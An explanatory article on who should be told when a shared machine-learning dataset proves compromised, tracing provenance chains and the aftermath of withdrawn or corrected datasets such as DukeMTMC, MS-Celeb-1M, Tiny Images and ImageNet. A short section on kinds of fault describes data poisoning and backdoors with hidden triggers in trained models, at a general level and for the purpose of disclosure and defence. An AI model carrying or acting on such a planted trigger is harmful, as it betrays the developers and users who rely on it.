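# Who should be notified when a widely used training dataset is found compromised

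## How training data reaches models, and who could be told of a fault

A training dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, passages of text or rows of medical measurements, from which a machine-learning model learns a task. Many datasets are open, meaning anyone can download them and train models on them. Developers rely on them because gathering and labelling examples is slow and expensive. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) compares these shared datasets to a public well, because thousands of researchers use the most popular ones and a fault in one reaches everyone who uses it.

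A dataset is compromised if it contains items that somebody planted, labelled wrongly or had no right to include, or if an attacker could still alter its contents. Often nobody discovers the fault until many people have copied the data and trained models on it. Someone then has to decide who should be told, by whom, in what order and how soon.

In July 2026 Kaggle, a data repository that Google owns, deleted a collection of face photographs that researchers had used to train models to recognise stroke. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), the pictures included film stars, politicians and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not a stroke. At least two papers published in 2026 had used the photographs. When Kaggle removes a dataset, it writes to the uploader to explain why and how to appeal. Anyone else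 who visits the page gets a 404 error with no explanation. Retraction Watch asked how the users of a dataset learn of its removal, but the company did not address the question.

### One photograph, from source to user

Four of the pictures came from a paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician at Queensland University of Technology, found the match with a reverse image search. A source website like the journal's rarely learns that someone has copied its pictures into a dataset, so it knows almost nothing about the next party in the chain, but it can still act on a warning. Barnett had told Kaggle months earlier that the collection was "scientific nonsense", without result. He then alerted the journal, which complained about copyright, and the collection came down.

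A dataset's maintainer is whoever compiles it and answers for its contents, which on Kaggle is often a single user. A maintainer can correct labels, publish a list of the bad items or withdraw the dataset from distribution. Maintainers ought to know where their items came from, but some leave no record. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that Gibson, a doctoral researcher who works with Barnett, searched for the origins of health datasets on Kaggle and found "no information at all". Maintainers also usually have no list of the people who downloaded the dataset, because somebody else handles the downloads.

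A dataset's host can record which account downloaded which file if it requires a login, and so may be the only party able to write to the people who have the data. Kaggle, for example, hosts more than 550,000 datasets and has 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. A host can also put a notice on the dataset's page. Deleting the page stops new downloads from that site, but it also removes the one place where a later visitor would look for the reason.

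The host cannot see where the photograph goes through copies and derivatives. A derivative is a dataset built from another one, such as a subset, a cleaned copy or a version with new labels. Its maker knows which dataset it came from, but the maintainer of that dataset may never learn that the derivative exists. Kaggle had removed a set of more than 2,900 children's faces, labelled autistic or not autistic, by May 2022. Its creator then put the files on Google Drive, and investigators at the publisher Springer Nature later found two apparent replicas that other Kaggle users had posted, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. If the maker of a derivative is warned, they can remove the bad items and pass the warning on. Otherwise, they will keep distributing those items without knowing about the fault.

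Language-model data has the same problem on a larger scale. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traces a family of datasets back to five core sources. These datasets are used for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the model's answers. Later datasets had reused a sizeable part of two of the sources without explicit attribution, and finding this out took laborious reading of repositories, blogs and papers. *OpenDataArena* (2025) also describes records as scattered and rarely in a standard form.

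The next group is downstream developers, who train models on the dataset or a derivative, or fine-tune (train further) models that already learned from either. They can check their own copy of the data, test the model, retrain it and alert their customers. They generally know what they downloaded, but many do not publish it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected 152,246 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They could link only 39,942 of them, about a quarter, to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for the models from which each was derived. Companies may have better private records, but an outsider trying to give a warning cannot read them.

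Some downstream developers never use the dataset directly. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, came with a trained classifier that people could use without the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that, of 50 NudeNet-related academic projects reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. A message to everyone who downloaded the images would have missed most of these projects.

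A company that deploys somebody else's model may know little about the data used to train it. If warned of a fault, it could question the supplier, switch to another model or suspend the feature. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agency wrote with American and allied partners, advises such companies to ask for a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised data. The advice is sensible, but because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier can honestly sign it for compromised data if nobody has announced the fault.

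Users come last in the chain. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, find that users can often see little of what lies upstream, though large corporate customers can put pressure on suppliers. A hospital told of a fault could stop using the model and review decisions already made with it. This is a realistic case. Barnett's team traced two other Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes, through the medical literature. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (2026), they report 125 studies that built prediction models on these datasets, and evidence that three of the models had reached clinical practice. According to The Medical Republic, developers had built another 11 into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public.

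People at every stage of this chain know more about where their material came from than about where it went, but a warning has to reach the people who used it next. The chain lacks traceability, which *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) defines as the ability to list and verify every ancestor and descendant of a dataset or model. Ordinary software is nearly traceable because a developer can rebuild a program from its declared inputs. A model is harder to trace because it can descend from several models and datasets at once, and a second training run on the same data will not reproduce it exactly. Its makers also have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose its ancestry.

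Licence notices give a rough idea of how often information attached to a dataset reaches the models and applications built on it. Common open licences require people to pass on the original copyright notice. Yet Jewitt and colleagues found that when a dataset carried a proper notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept that notice, and only 5.75% of applications kept a compliant notice from the model they used. A warning that a maintainer writes two years later would probably reach even fewer unless somebody deliberately sends it on, because it wasn't there to copy when the dataset or model was reused.

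### Datasets of files and datasets of links

The stroke photographs were distributed as files. A dataset distributed this way contains the pictures themselves, so everyone who downloads a given release gets the same ones, and the maintainer can say exactly which are bad. But deleting the originals does not remove the copies on downloaders' disks.

A link dataset is a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, from which each developer downloads the content. Maintainers choose this form because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would fill several hundred terabytes. The list stays fixed but the linked pages change, so two developers who download the same entry in different years can get different images, neither of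 which necessarily matches what the maintainer saw. A warning about a link dataset therefore has to include both the affected entry and the dates when the bad content was online. It may also have to reach whoever wrote the download program, often a third party.

A cryptographic hash helps with both forms. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If the maintainer publishes a hash for each item, a developer can confirm that a downloaded picture is the one the maintainer indexed. Developers can also search their own copies using a list of the bad items' hashes, so nobody has to redistribute the items, which is especially important when they are illegal. This method finds only exact copies, because cropping or resizing a picture changes its hash even though a person would see the same face.

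### People outside the chain

Several of the dental journal's photographs appear to show a minor. Barnett says the paper's authors obtained consent and did not expect the pictures to spread across the internet. People who appear in a dataset have no role in the chain and usually don't know they are in it, yet they may have the strongest claim to know. Finding them can be hard, and a careless search can expose them further. Barnett could look for the dental patients through the journal and the paper's author, but the images of children in the autism dataset came from various websites, with no names attached.

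Child-protection bodies can check suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which an ordinary maintainer should not collect because possessing it is illegal in most countries. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, examined NudeNet with image-matching technology and manual review. It found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors, and sent a removal notice to the dataset's host, Academic Torrents. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* describes how researchers who found such material through LAION-5B reported the image addresses to the Canadian charity and its American counterpart. Police, privacy regulators and medical-device regulators may also need to be notified, sometimes because the law requires it.

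Journals and conferences matter because researchers find datasets in published papers. After Springer Nature learned how the autism dataset was made, it searched its own publications, planned 38 retractions and began contacting other publishers. The Transmitter counted at least 90 publications citing some version of the dataset. The engineering society IEEE later attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, but several papers from other publishers remained online unretracted, according to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

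A criticism that is only published in the literature can even be used to defend the dataset it criticized. In July 2026 a preprint justified its use of Kaggle's "Stroke Prediction Dataset" on the ground that the dataset was "widely adopted", with more than 100 articles using it. Retraction Watch traced the figure to a count in Barnett's own work, which was meant to show how far unreliable data had spread.

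### Four kinds of fault

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing items in training data so that models trained on it misbehave. Lohn's simplest example is a data collector who relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. A subtler attack plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. In an example from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a poisoned image classifier would return the attacker's chosen label for any picture containing a small square of white pixels. Anyone issuing a warning about planted items has to give developers enough detail to test their models without revealing a working trigger to people who would use it.

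Accidental labelling errors, such as Bell's palsy labelled as stroke, usually give an attacker little to exploit, so the maintainer can publish the full list of errors and the corrected labels immediately.

A warning about unlawful or private content should reach the people who can remove it and the people who hold copies, without telling everyone else where to find it.

If nobody has yet exploited a weakness, such as a list of web addresses that an attacker could take over, there is time to tell the maintainer privately first and the public after an agreed delay. This is called coordinated disclosure.

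Real cases are harder to classify. A wrong label looks the same whether someone added it maliciously or carelessly, and the first person to notice it may have to report it without knowing which. The stroke collection had wrong labels, private medical photographs and copyright problems. Kaggle acted on the copyright complaint after complaints about the science had failed, and Barnett now intends to use copyright again. Whether a host acts can depend on which fault a report names, even when a different fault does more harm.

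### What a warning can cost

A public warning also reaches attackers. If a weakness has not yet been exploited, the warning may show them how to exploit it. If the fault is a backdoor, the danger lies in models already running. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes poisoning that lies dormant until a crisis or a chosen trigger activates it, and anyone who learns the trigger could try it on a model whose owner has not yet repaired it. But if nobody is warned, that owner has no reason to check the model.

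The other burden falls on the people who receive the warning. Deleting a picture from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The most direct remedy is to retrain the model without the picture, which few developers of large models can afford to do often. Machine unlearning, a group of methods meant to remove the influence of chosen items without starting over, is intended to be cheaper, but Hershkovitz counts it among remedies that are still "immature and costly". A small laboratory that fine-tuned somebody else's model may be unable to retrain the original because it never had the data.

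Keeping a fault secret for a month may give a maintainer time to fix it before attackers find it, but during that month other people will keep downloading the dataset and training models that they may later have to replace.

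## DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images: datasets withdrawn with little notice

Kaggle's unexplained deletion of the stroke photographs had well-known precedents. Between April 2019 and June 2020, maintainers withdrew three popular image datasets after researchers and journalists criticised them. The DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M websites gave no explanation for the removals. The maintainers of Tiny Images published a letter asking people to stop using it and delete their copies. Researchers' later use of the three datasets gives some evidence of how much a notice achieves, though the withdrawals weren't designed as an experiment.

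### How each dataset came down

In March 2014, researchers at Duke University used eight cameras to record about 2,000 people on campus, mostly students walking between classes. In 2016 they put the footage online as DukeMTMC, a benchmark for comparing software that follows people from one camera to another. In *Duke MTMC Dataset*, Harvey traced the dataset's use by surveillance companies and Chinese military institutions.

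Press reports led Duke's ethics board to investigate. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the board had approved indoor filming and a dataset available only on request, but the researchers had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. The site came down on 25 April 2019. A university vice president told the newspaper that Duke had "no way of knowing" how people had used the data. Under the approved plan, Duke would at least have had a record of who had requested the data.

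In June, Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the same student newspaper. He admitted both departures from the board's guidance but did not ask anyone to stop using the data. A researcher elsewhere who visited the dataset's web page found only an error message.

Microsoft Research released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to train face recognition. It contained about ten million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, gathered from the web without their consent. Many of the "celebrities" were journalists, academics and activists, and Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, found critics of face recognition among them. Microsoft quietly took the dataset down in April 2019, and the news came out only when the Financial Times reported it in June. Microsoft told the newspaper that "the research challenge is over". It added that the database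 had been run by an employee who had since left, according to Perala (2019), in *Microsoft takes down open source face database*. Users could not tell from either explanation whether to stop training on the faces. That November, Microsoft researchers posted a paper on a model of facial movements that they had trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and they released a smaller version of the dataset with it.

Tiny Images was a collection of about 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square. Researchers at MIT and New York University built it by running nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, through image search engines. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that some of its category labels were racist and misogynistic slurs. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 pictures under a single racial slur, as well as sexual photographs taken without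 consent. According to Gizmodo Australia, The Register, a technology news site, says it alerted MIT to the findings.

The three maintainers then took Tiny Images offline and published their letter, which TNW (2020) reprinted. They explained that the offensive labels came from automated collection, and that manual checking could not guarantee a clean dataset because there were too many pictures, each too small to recognise easily. They asked others to "refrain from using it in future and also delete any existing copies". *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a standard report for withdrawals, examined six full or partial withdrawals and found such an instruction only in this one.

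### Where the data went

Closing the websites did little to remove the data. Within two months, MS-Celeb-1M was back on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers. People had downloaded that copy 44 times by 10 June 2019, according to Harvey. The organisers of a face-recognition contest at a major conference that October also offered a 25-gigabyte download of cropped faces from MS-Celeb-1M.

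The fullest count of later use comes from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021). The three Princeton researchers searched Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, for work that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or a known derivative of either, including pre-trained models that others could reuse. They found 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 1,393 for DukeMTMC. Peng read a 20% sample of each set, spread across publication years, and recorded whether each paper had used the data or only cited it. He coded 946 papers in total, including those on a third dataset that remained online.

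In the sampled papers from 2020, he found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC:

| How papers from 2020 used the data | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derived dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Pre-trained model | 26 | 0 |
| Total in the 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 and 365 uses across all the papers found. For anyone planning a warning, how researchers obtained the data matters more than these totals. Sixty-three of the DukeMTMC uses came through one derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures for recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras, which stayed online after Duke closed the original site. Almost half of the MS-Celeb-1M uses came through a trained model, so those researchers may never have handled the photographs.

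Peng and colleagues also found that five derived datasets containing MS-Celeb-1M images were still available, one of them by email request, as were two containing DukeMTMC images. On GitHub, 20 repositories still offered models pre-trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft's licence had prohibited redistributing the dataset or its derivatives, but the licence had disappeared along with the website. Anyone who found a copy later would have had to search a web archive to learn of the ban.

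All these figures are lower bounds. Semantic Scholar does not index every paper, and when the researchers repeated their search in August 2021, they found more papers from 2020 than before. They could search only for derivatives they knew about, and nobody keeps a complete list. Some papers were too vague to classify fully, including seven that used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M without specifying which of several. The figures also omit companies that trained products on the data but published nothing. However, a paper published in 2020 may describe work that began before April 2019, so the count does not show how many researchers knew of a withdrawal and carried on.

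The same group, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, had already made a separate count for DukeMTMC in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*. They found at least 135 papers that used its data and came out after June 2019, which they took as the date of withdrawal. At least 116 of these used derivatives. The two counts probably share many papers, so adding them together would be wrong, but both indicate that most people were getting the data from somewhere other than Duke.

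*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) found only four machine-learning projects on GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M on 10 December 2022, and contrasted this with the 21 repositories that the Princeton group had identified. Some projects may well have dropped the dataset, but the gap may also reflect how the two groups searched. Chen and colleagues searched Google for the dataset's name plus "GitHub", which can miss the many projects whose developers write "MS1M" or give only the model's name. The Princeton researchers looked for repositories containing any of six kinds of model that developers commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

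The fall from 21 to four is therefore weak evidence of a decline. Comparing four projects with 54 uses in papers is even less useful, since thousands of people can download a model from one repository. But the low number suggests that a maintainer who searches for a withdrawn dataset by name will miss many of the people who need a warning. For example, Chen and colleagues found two projects using Tiny Images, but in a separate survey of popular repositories, ten of the 116 that named their datasets used CIFAR, a family of labelled sets of pictures taken from Tiny Images.

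### Still in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers give no overall count, but they show that researchers never stopped using either dataset. For face recognition, they mostly use cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M. *MSConv* (2025) uses MS1MV3, which has 5.1 million pictures of 93,000 people, for training and describes it as widely used. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) notes that the creators of MS-Celeb-1M withdrew it for lack of consent, but still lists MS1MV3 in a table of influential datasets. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of methods for disguising faces, uses an earlier cleaned version, MS1MV2. Its ethics statement acknowledges the lack of consent and the "community scrutiny" of MS-Celeb-1M. It also gives the licence as "research-only", although Microsoft's licence had prohibited distributing any derivatives.

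In November 2026, *Contamination at the Operating Point* compared MS1MV3 with WebFace42M, another large face dataset, and flagged 82,780 people in MS1MV3, nearly nine in ten, as appearing in both. So even if everyone deleted MS-Celeb-1M and all its derivatives, most of the people in MS1MV3 would still have their faces in WebFace42M.

DukeMTMC remains a standard test for recognising pedestrians. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) lists it among the two datasets used most in the studies reviewed, and notes that Duke has retracted it "although some works continue to use it". *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) includes the ReID derivative among its nine test datasets. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports results on three DukeMTMC derivatives. It notes that the creators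 had abandoned the data over privacy, and states that the related code and trained models will not be released. Withholding them stops one route by which the data spreads, but the study still used the pictures.

### Would a clearer notice have helped?

Peng and colleagues argue that the silence around DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M may have confused users and so contributed to continued use. This is plausible, since Microsoft's own researchers either had not heard the news or did not think it applied to them. But confusion cannot be the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues also found five Reddit posts from people looking for the withdrawn datasets. One came from a student who knew that DukeMTMC was unavailable but felt "stuck" because everyone in the field used it. Another mentioned the privacy investigation and asked where else to download the data. A third repeated the headline about Microsoft's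 removal of MS-Celeb-1M and asked whether anyone had a copy.

Tiny Images is the obvious comparison, because its maintainers told people plainly what to do. It had been popular, with more than 1,700 citations of the paper that introduced it, according to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020). The Princeton group did not measure its use after the letter, and no equivalent count seems to exist. The best evidence of later use comes from three papers in the same narrow field, in which researchers train models to recognise when a picture is unlike anything they have learned. Tiny Images had been a convenient source of such pictures.

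*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) links to the letter and uses OpenImages instead for its main experiments. It also reports results with Tiny Images, partly because the older methods it compares against came as models already trained on that dataset. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) mention the ethical problems and use a cleaned subset of 300,000 pictures instead. All three papers also use CIFAR.

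The letter reached some researchers and changed what they did, even four years later. It may also have missed many others, but their number is unknown because researchers who had never heard of the letter would have had no reason to mention it. Tiny Images was also easier to give up than DukeMTMC. Researchers can replace one source of background pictures with another, but those who drop DukeMTMC-ReID can no longer compare their results with years of earlier work.

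In the letter, as TNW reprinted it, the maintainers asked people to stop using "the dataset" but gave no guidance about subsets. The researchers who chose the cleaned 300,000 pictures evidently thought they were complying responsibly. However, the maintainers had withdrawn the whole collection because they doubted that anyone could check it completely. Luccioni and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 remained active without any systematic re-examination. A better notice would have listed the known derivatives and whether each could still be used.

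Retracted scientific papers provide a larger sample of what happens after an explicit notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a public index, contained 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. Even so, work published a year or more after the retraction cited 212 of the 400 (53%). Some of these citations may have been critical, but the researchers could not reliably establish how many. The study also checked 145 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models. For 115 of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. A developer who trains on peS2o therefore gets most of these papers without the warning, even though it is easy to find in OpenAlex.

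An explicit notice probably would have reduced the use of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M somewhat, mainly among researchers who wanted to do the right thing and checked. It would have worked much better if the makers of DukeMTMC-ReID and the pre-trained face models had posted it on their own pages, where most later users got the data.

### From consent to poisoning

Duke, Microsoft and the Tiny Images maintainers were responding to complaints about consent and offensive labels, not to data planted to make models misbehave. But a poisoned picture would spread through the same torrents, subsets and pre-trained models. Even maintainers who prepare for this in advance cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. *HABIT* (2026), a collection of videos for training robots, promises to remove a participant's recordings from every copy its maintainers control within fourteen business days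 of a request, but it warns participants of this limit.

A model trained on DukeMTMC works just as well after the withdrawal, and the harm falls on the students in the footage. A developer whose data contains a backdoor, by contrast, has a selfish reason to act. That should make warnings about poisoning more effective, but researchers kept using Kaggle's health datasets even though the faults undermined their own results. When Barnett and Gibson publicly questioned one paper, its corresponding author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data, according to Retraction Watch. The journal later retracted the paper. By July 2026 journals had retracted several papers based on the doubtful Kaggle datasets, but Retraction Watch found that others had since appeared.

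Consent problems and planted pictures also need different remedies. A cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M has fewer mislabelled faces, but the people in it still never agreed to take part, so a warning about consent has to cover the whole dataset. If someone has planted 200 bad pictures, a maintainer who can identify them all can publish their hashes and let everyone keep the rest. The maker of each derivative would still have to check which of the 200 survived, and the published hashes wouldn't match any that had been cropped or resized. People using a pre-trained model would have no pictures to check, so they would need to know which version of the dataset the model's developer had used, and often no one has recorded it.

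The maintainer of a poisoned dataset may have to withhold details of the trigger, but withdrawing the data silently would leave later users of surviving copies with no warning. For example, Academic Torrents' *Duke MTMC Dataset* page offers DukeMTMC-ReID as a 162-megabyte download. The description gives the number of pictures and people but does not mention the withdrawal, and the licence field is blank.

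## ImageNet: labels corrected while the dataset stayed in use

ImageNet attracted some of the same criticism as Tiny Images, but its maintainers revised it instead of withdrawing it. It was announced in 2009 and contains about 14 million photographs in some 22,000 WordNet categories. Its makers gathered the pictures much as the makers of Tiny Images had, but they also paid online workers to check that each picture matched its category. Most researchers use a smaller part with 1,000 categories, such as dog breeds and vehicles, which came from a contest called the ImageNet Challenge. They train a model on one set of pictures and measure its accuracy on a separate test set, usually 50,000 "validation" pictures.

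### Two revisions announced on a website

The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people. Some were slurs, and others, such as "philanthropist", described things that a photograph cannot show. In January 2019 the maintainers disabled downloads of the full collection while they reviewed these categories, and on 17 September they explained the review on the ImageNet website. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, judged 1,593 categories offensive or potentially offensive, and planned to remove them along with 600,040 images. By then the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford had drawn attention to the labels with ImageNet Roulette, a project that applied them to visitors' photographs. They responded that the project had "achieved its aims", according to The Art Newspaper (2019).

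The September post linked to a list of the 1,593 categories' identification numbers, so anyone with an old copy could delete those categories immediately. In October the maintainers added that they would release the first updates by the end of the year and "notify our community". On 11 March 2021 they announced that the full download no longer contained the rejected categories (ImageNet, 2021). By then they had also dropped categories that were hard to picture, leaving 158 categories of people. They reported removing 2,702 categories in total, but the old and new versions differ by 2,674 according to the counts in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024).

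The 2021 notice also announced a version of the Challenge pictures with blurred faces. The maintainers planned for it to replace the unblurred version, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*. Three years later, Luccioni and Crawford found both versions on the website.

Before recommending the blurred pictures, the maintainers tested how well models trained on them would perform. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, 17% of the total, using face-detection software and paid workers. They then trained 15 model designs from scratch on the original pictures, on versions with the faces blurred and on versions with the faces covered, repeating each run three times. Blurring lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, from about 70%, and by 1.0 point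 at most. Models trained on blurred pictures also did about as well as the others when adapted to four further tasks.

The losses were larger for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. For harmonicas and masks, the share of pictures with the correct label among the model's five best guesses fell by almost nine percentage points. Most users could safely switch to the blurred version without a special warning, but somebody building a mask detector would need to know about the drop.

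### Old versions in new models

Luccioni and Crawford checked which version of the full ImageNet developers had used to train 65 models in a popular online library. Only one was trained on the 2021 version. Another 24 were trained on the 2011 version, which the official website no longer offers, and 38 on variants that Google and Microsoft kept private. Most of the models were older than the revision, so we can't tell from them whether the notice worked. But of the 20 trained after the revision, 19 used older data.

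Some developers may have kept the old version to compare their models fairly with earlier ones. The person categories may also have seemed unimportant. Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* notes that researchers had rarely used them. However, anyone who trains on the full 2011 collection still uses those categories.

Luccioni and Crawford found that the new version still contained 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories under other labels, because many pictures had belonged to several categories. Some pictures from "cover girl", for example, appeared under "G-string". A list of the removed pictures' hashes would have helped the maintainers find exact copies.

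### How researchers found the wrong labels

People can spot an offensive category from its name, but they have to look at an image to tell whether its label is wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a method called confident learning to choose which items people should check in ten popular test sets. For each item, a model that had not trained on it estimated the probability of every possible label. From these estimates, the researchers worked out how often items of one class carried another class's label, such as tigers labelled "cheetah", and so the expected number of errors in each dataset. They flagged that many items, choosing those for which the model's probability for another label most exceeded its probability for the given one.

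The researchers then showed each flagged item to five online workers, who could choose the existing label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three workers accepted the existing label, it counted as an error. For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a sample. On average, they confirmed about half of the flagged errors.

| Test set | Contents | Estimated label errors |
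|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |

The average of 3.3% is a minimum because the workers never saw items that the method had missed. Experts who reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures found problems with 16% of the labels that the method had not flagged, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%.

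In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Much of the difference from Northcutt's estimate comes from how each team defined an error. Northcutt's experts counted pictures that showed both the labelled object and another one from ImageNet's list as errors, whereas Volkov's team accepted the original label if its object was in the picture.

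### What the corrections did to model rankings

Northcutt and colleagues found that their corrections hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the pictures whose labels they had corrected, the order almost reversed. The large model NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, because a model that repeats a wrong label cannot also give the right one. The reversal also suggests that the larger models had learned the labellers' mistakes. The corrected pictures made up 2.9% of the test set. If they had made up 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 overall.

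Volkov and colleagues' fuller correction did change the overall ranking. Among the ten models they tested, DINOv3 fell from fifth to seventh and SigLIP2 rose from sixth to fourth. GPT-5.4, a general model that handles text and images, gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained only 0.05. Scores based on the old labels probably understated how well models trained on other data could recognise objects. However, some of the gain may have come from the annotation process, because annotators could see suggestions from similar models while they worked.

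Most researchers still use ImageNet's 2012 labels, according to Volkov and colleagues. Several groups have published corrections, but the corrections conflict, and a researcher who adopts one can no longer compare results directly with older papers. Errors can be much more common in newer test sets. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the items checked in two tests of translation into formal logic, and correcting them raised models' scores by 11 to 23 points.

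### When a wrong label matters

Random errors in training labels can do little damage. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST for every correct one, and their model was still over 90% accurate. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks can tolerate such errors if they have enough data.

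The correct label can remain the most common one even when most labels are wrong. Suppose there are *K* classes, and each label has a probability *p* of being wrong, with every wrong label equally likely. The correct label then appears with probability 1 − *p*, and each wrong one with probability *p*/(*K* − 1). The correct label is the most common as long as *p* is less than (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes.

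This protection disappears when the errors follow a pattern. In a training set of 10,000 pictures, with 1,000 in each of ten classes, a 5% error rate means 500 wrong labels. If the errors are random, about 950 of the 1,000 ambulances still have the right label, and each wrong label appears on only five or six of them, so a model can still learn to recognise ambulances well. But if half the ambulances are red and the labellers mistook all 500 for fire engines, the model will learn the same mistake. It could still be 95% accurate overall while getting half of all ambulances wrong.

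A model that repeats that mistake would score higher on a test set with the same 500 errors. Suppose model A identifies every picture correctly, while model B calls red ambulances fire engines and gets another 200 pictures wrong. Their true scores are 100% and 93%, but with the faulty labels A scores 95% and B scores 98%, so a hospital would choose the worse model. If the 500 errors were random, A would still score 95%, and B would score about 88%.

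Most of the errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed were systematic, like the red ambulances. A more recent training dataset, a set of 7,000 maths problems called open-rs, also had systematic errors. *RREDCoT* (2026), a study of how to train reasoning models, found an error rate of 15% in open-rs. Nearly all the easy-looking problems that were marked "Hard" and had no worked solution had wrong answers. The researchers made a filtered version that kept only problems with worked solutions, but they described the errors in an appendix to their paper, where other people training on open-rs would have little reason to look.

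### A changelog or a direct warning

Every correction to a dataset, however small, should have a new version number and a dated changelog entry describing what changed. Data archives often reserve new identifiers for larger changes. UK Data Archive's *Collection level citation* requires them only for "high impact" changes, such as adding or removing a variable, and excludes typing errors and small label changes. SWISSUbase's *Data Versioning Policy* (2024) requires a new identifier for major corrections but only a new version number for minor ones.

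In machine learning, even small differences can cause confusion if nobody records them. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers used several versions of Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, for years without realising that the versions differed. As a result, the accuracy scores in many papers may not be comparable. Some maintainers now plan for this from the start. The maintainers of *RSVideo* (2026), a test set of satellite and aerial videos, promise a version identifier and a change record with every update.

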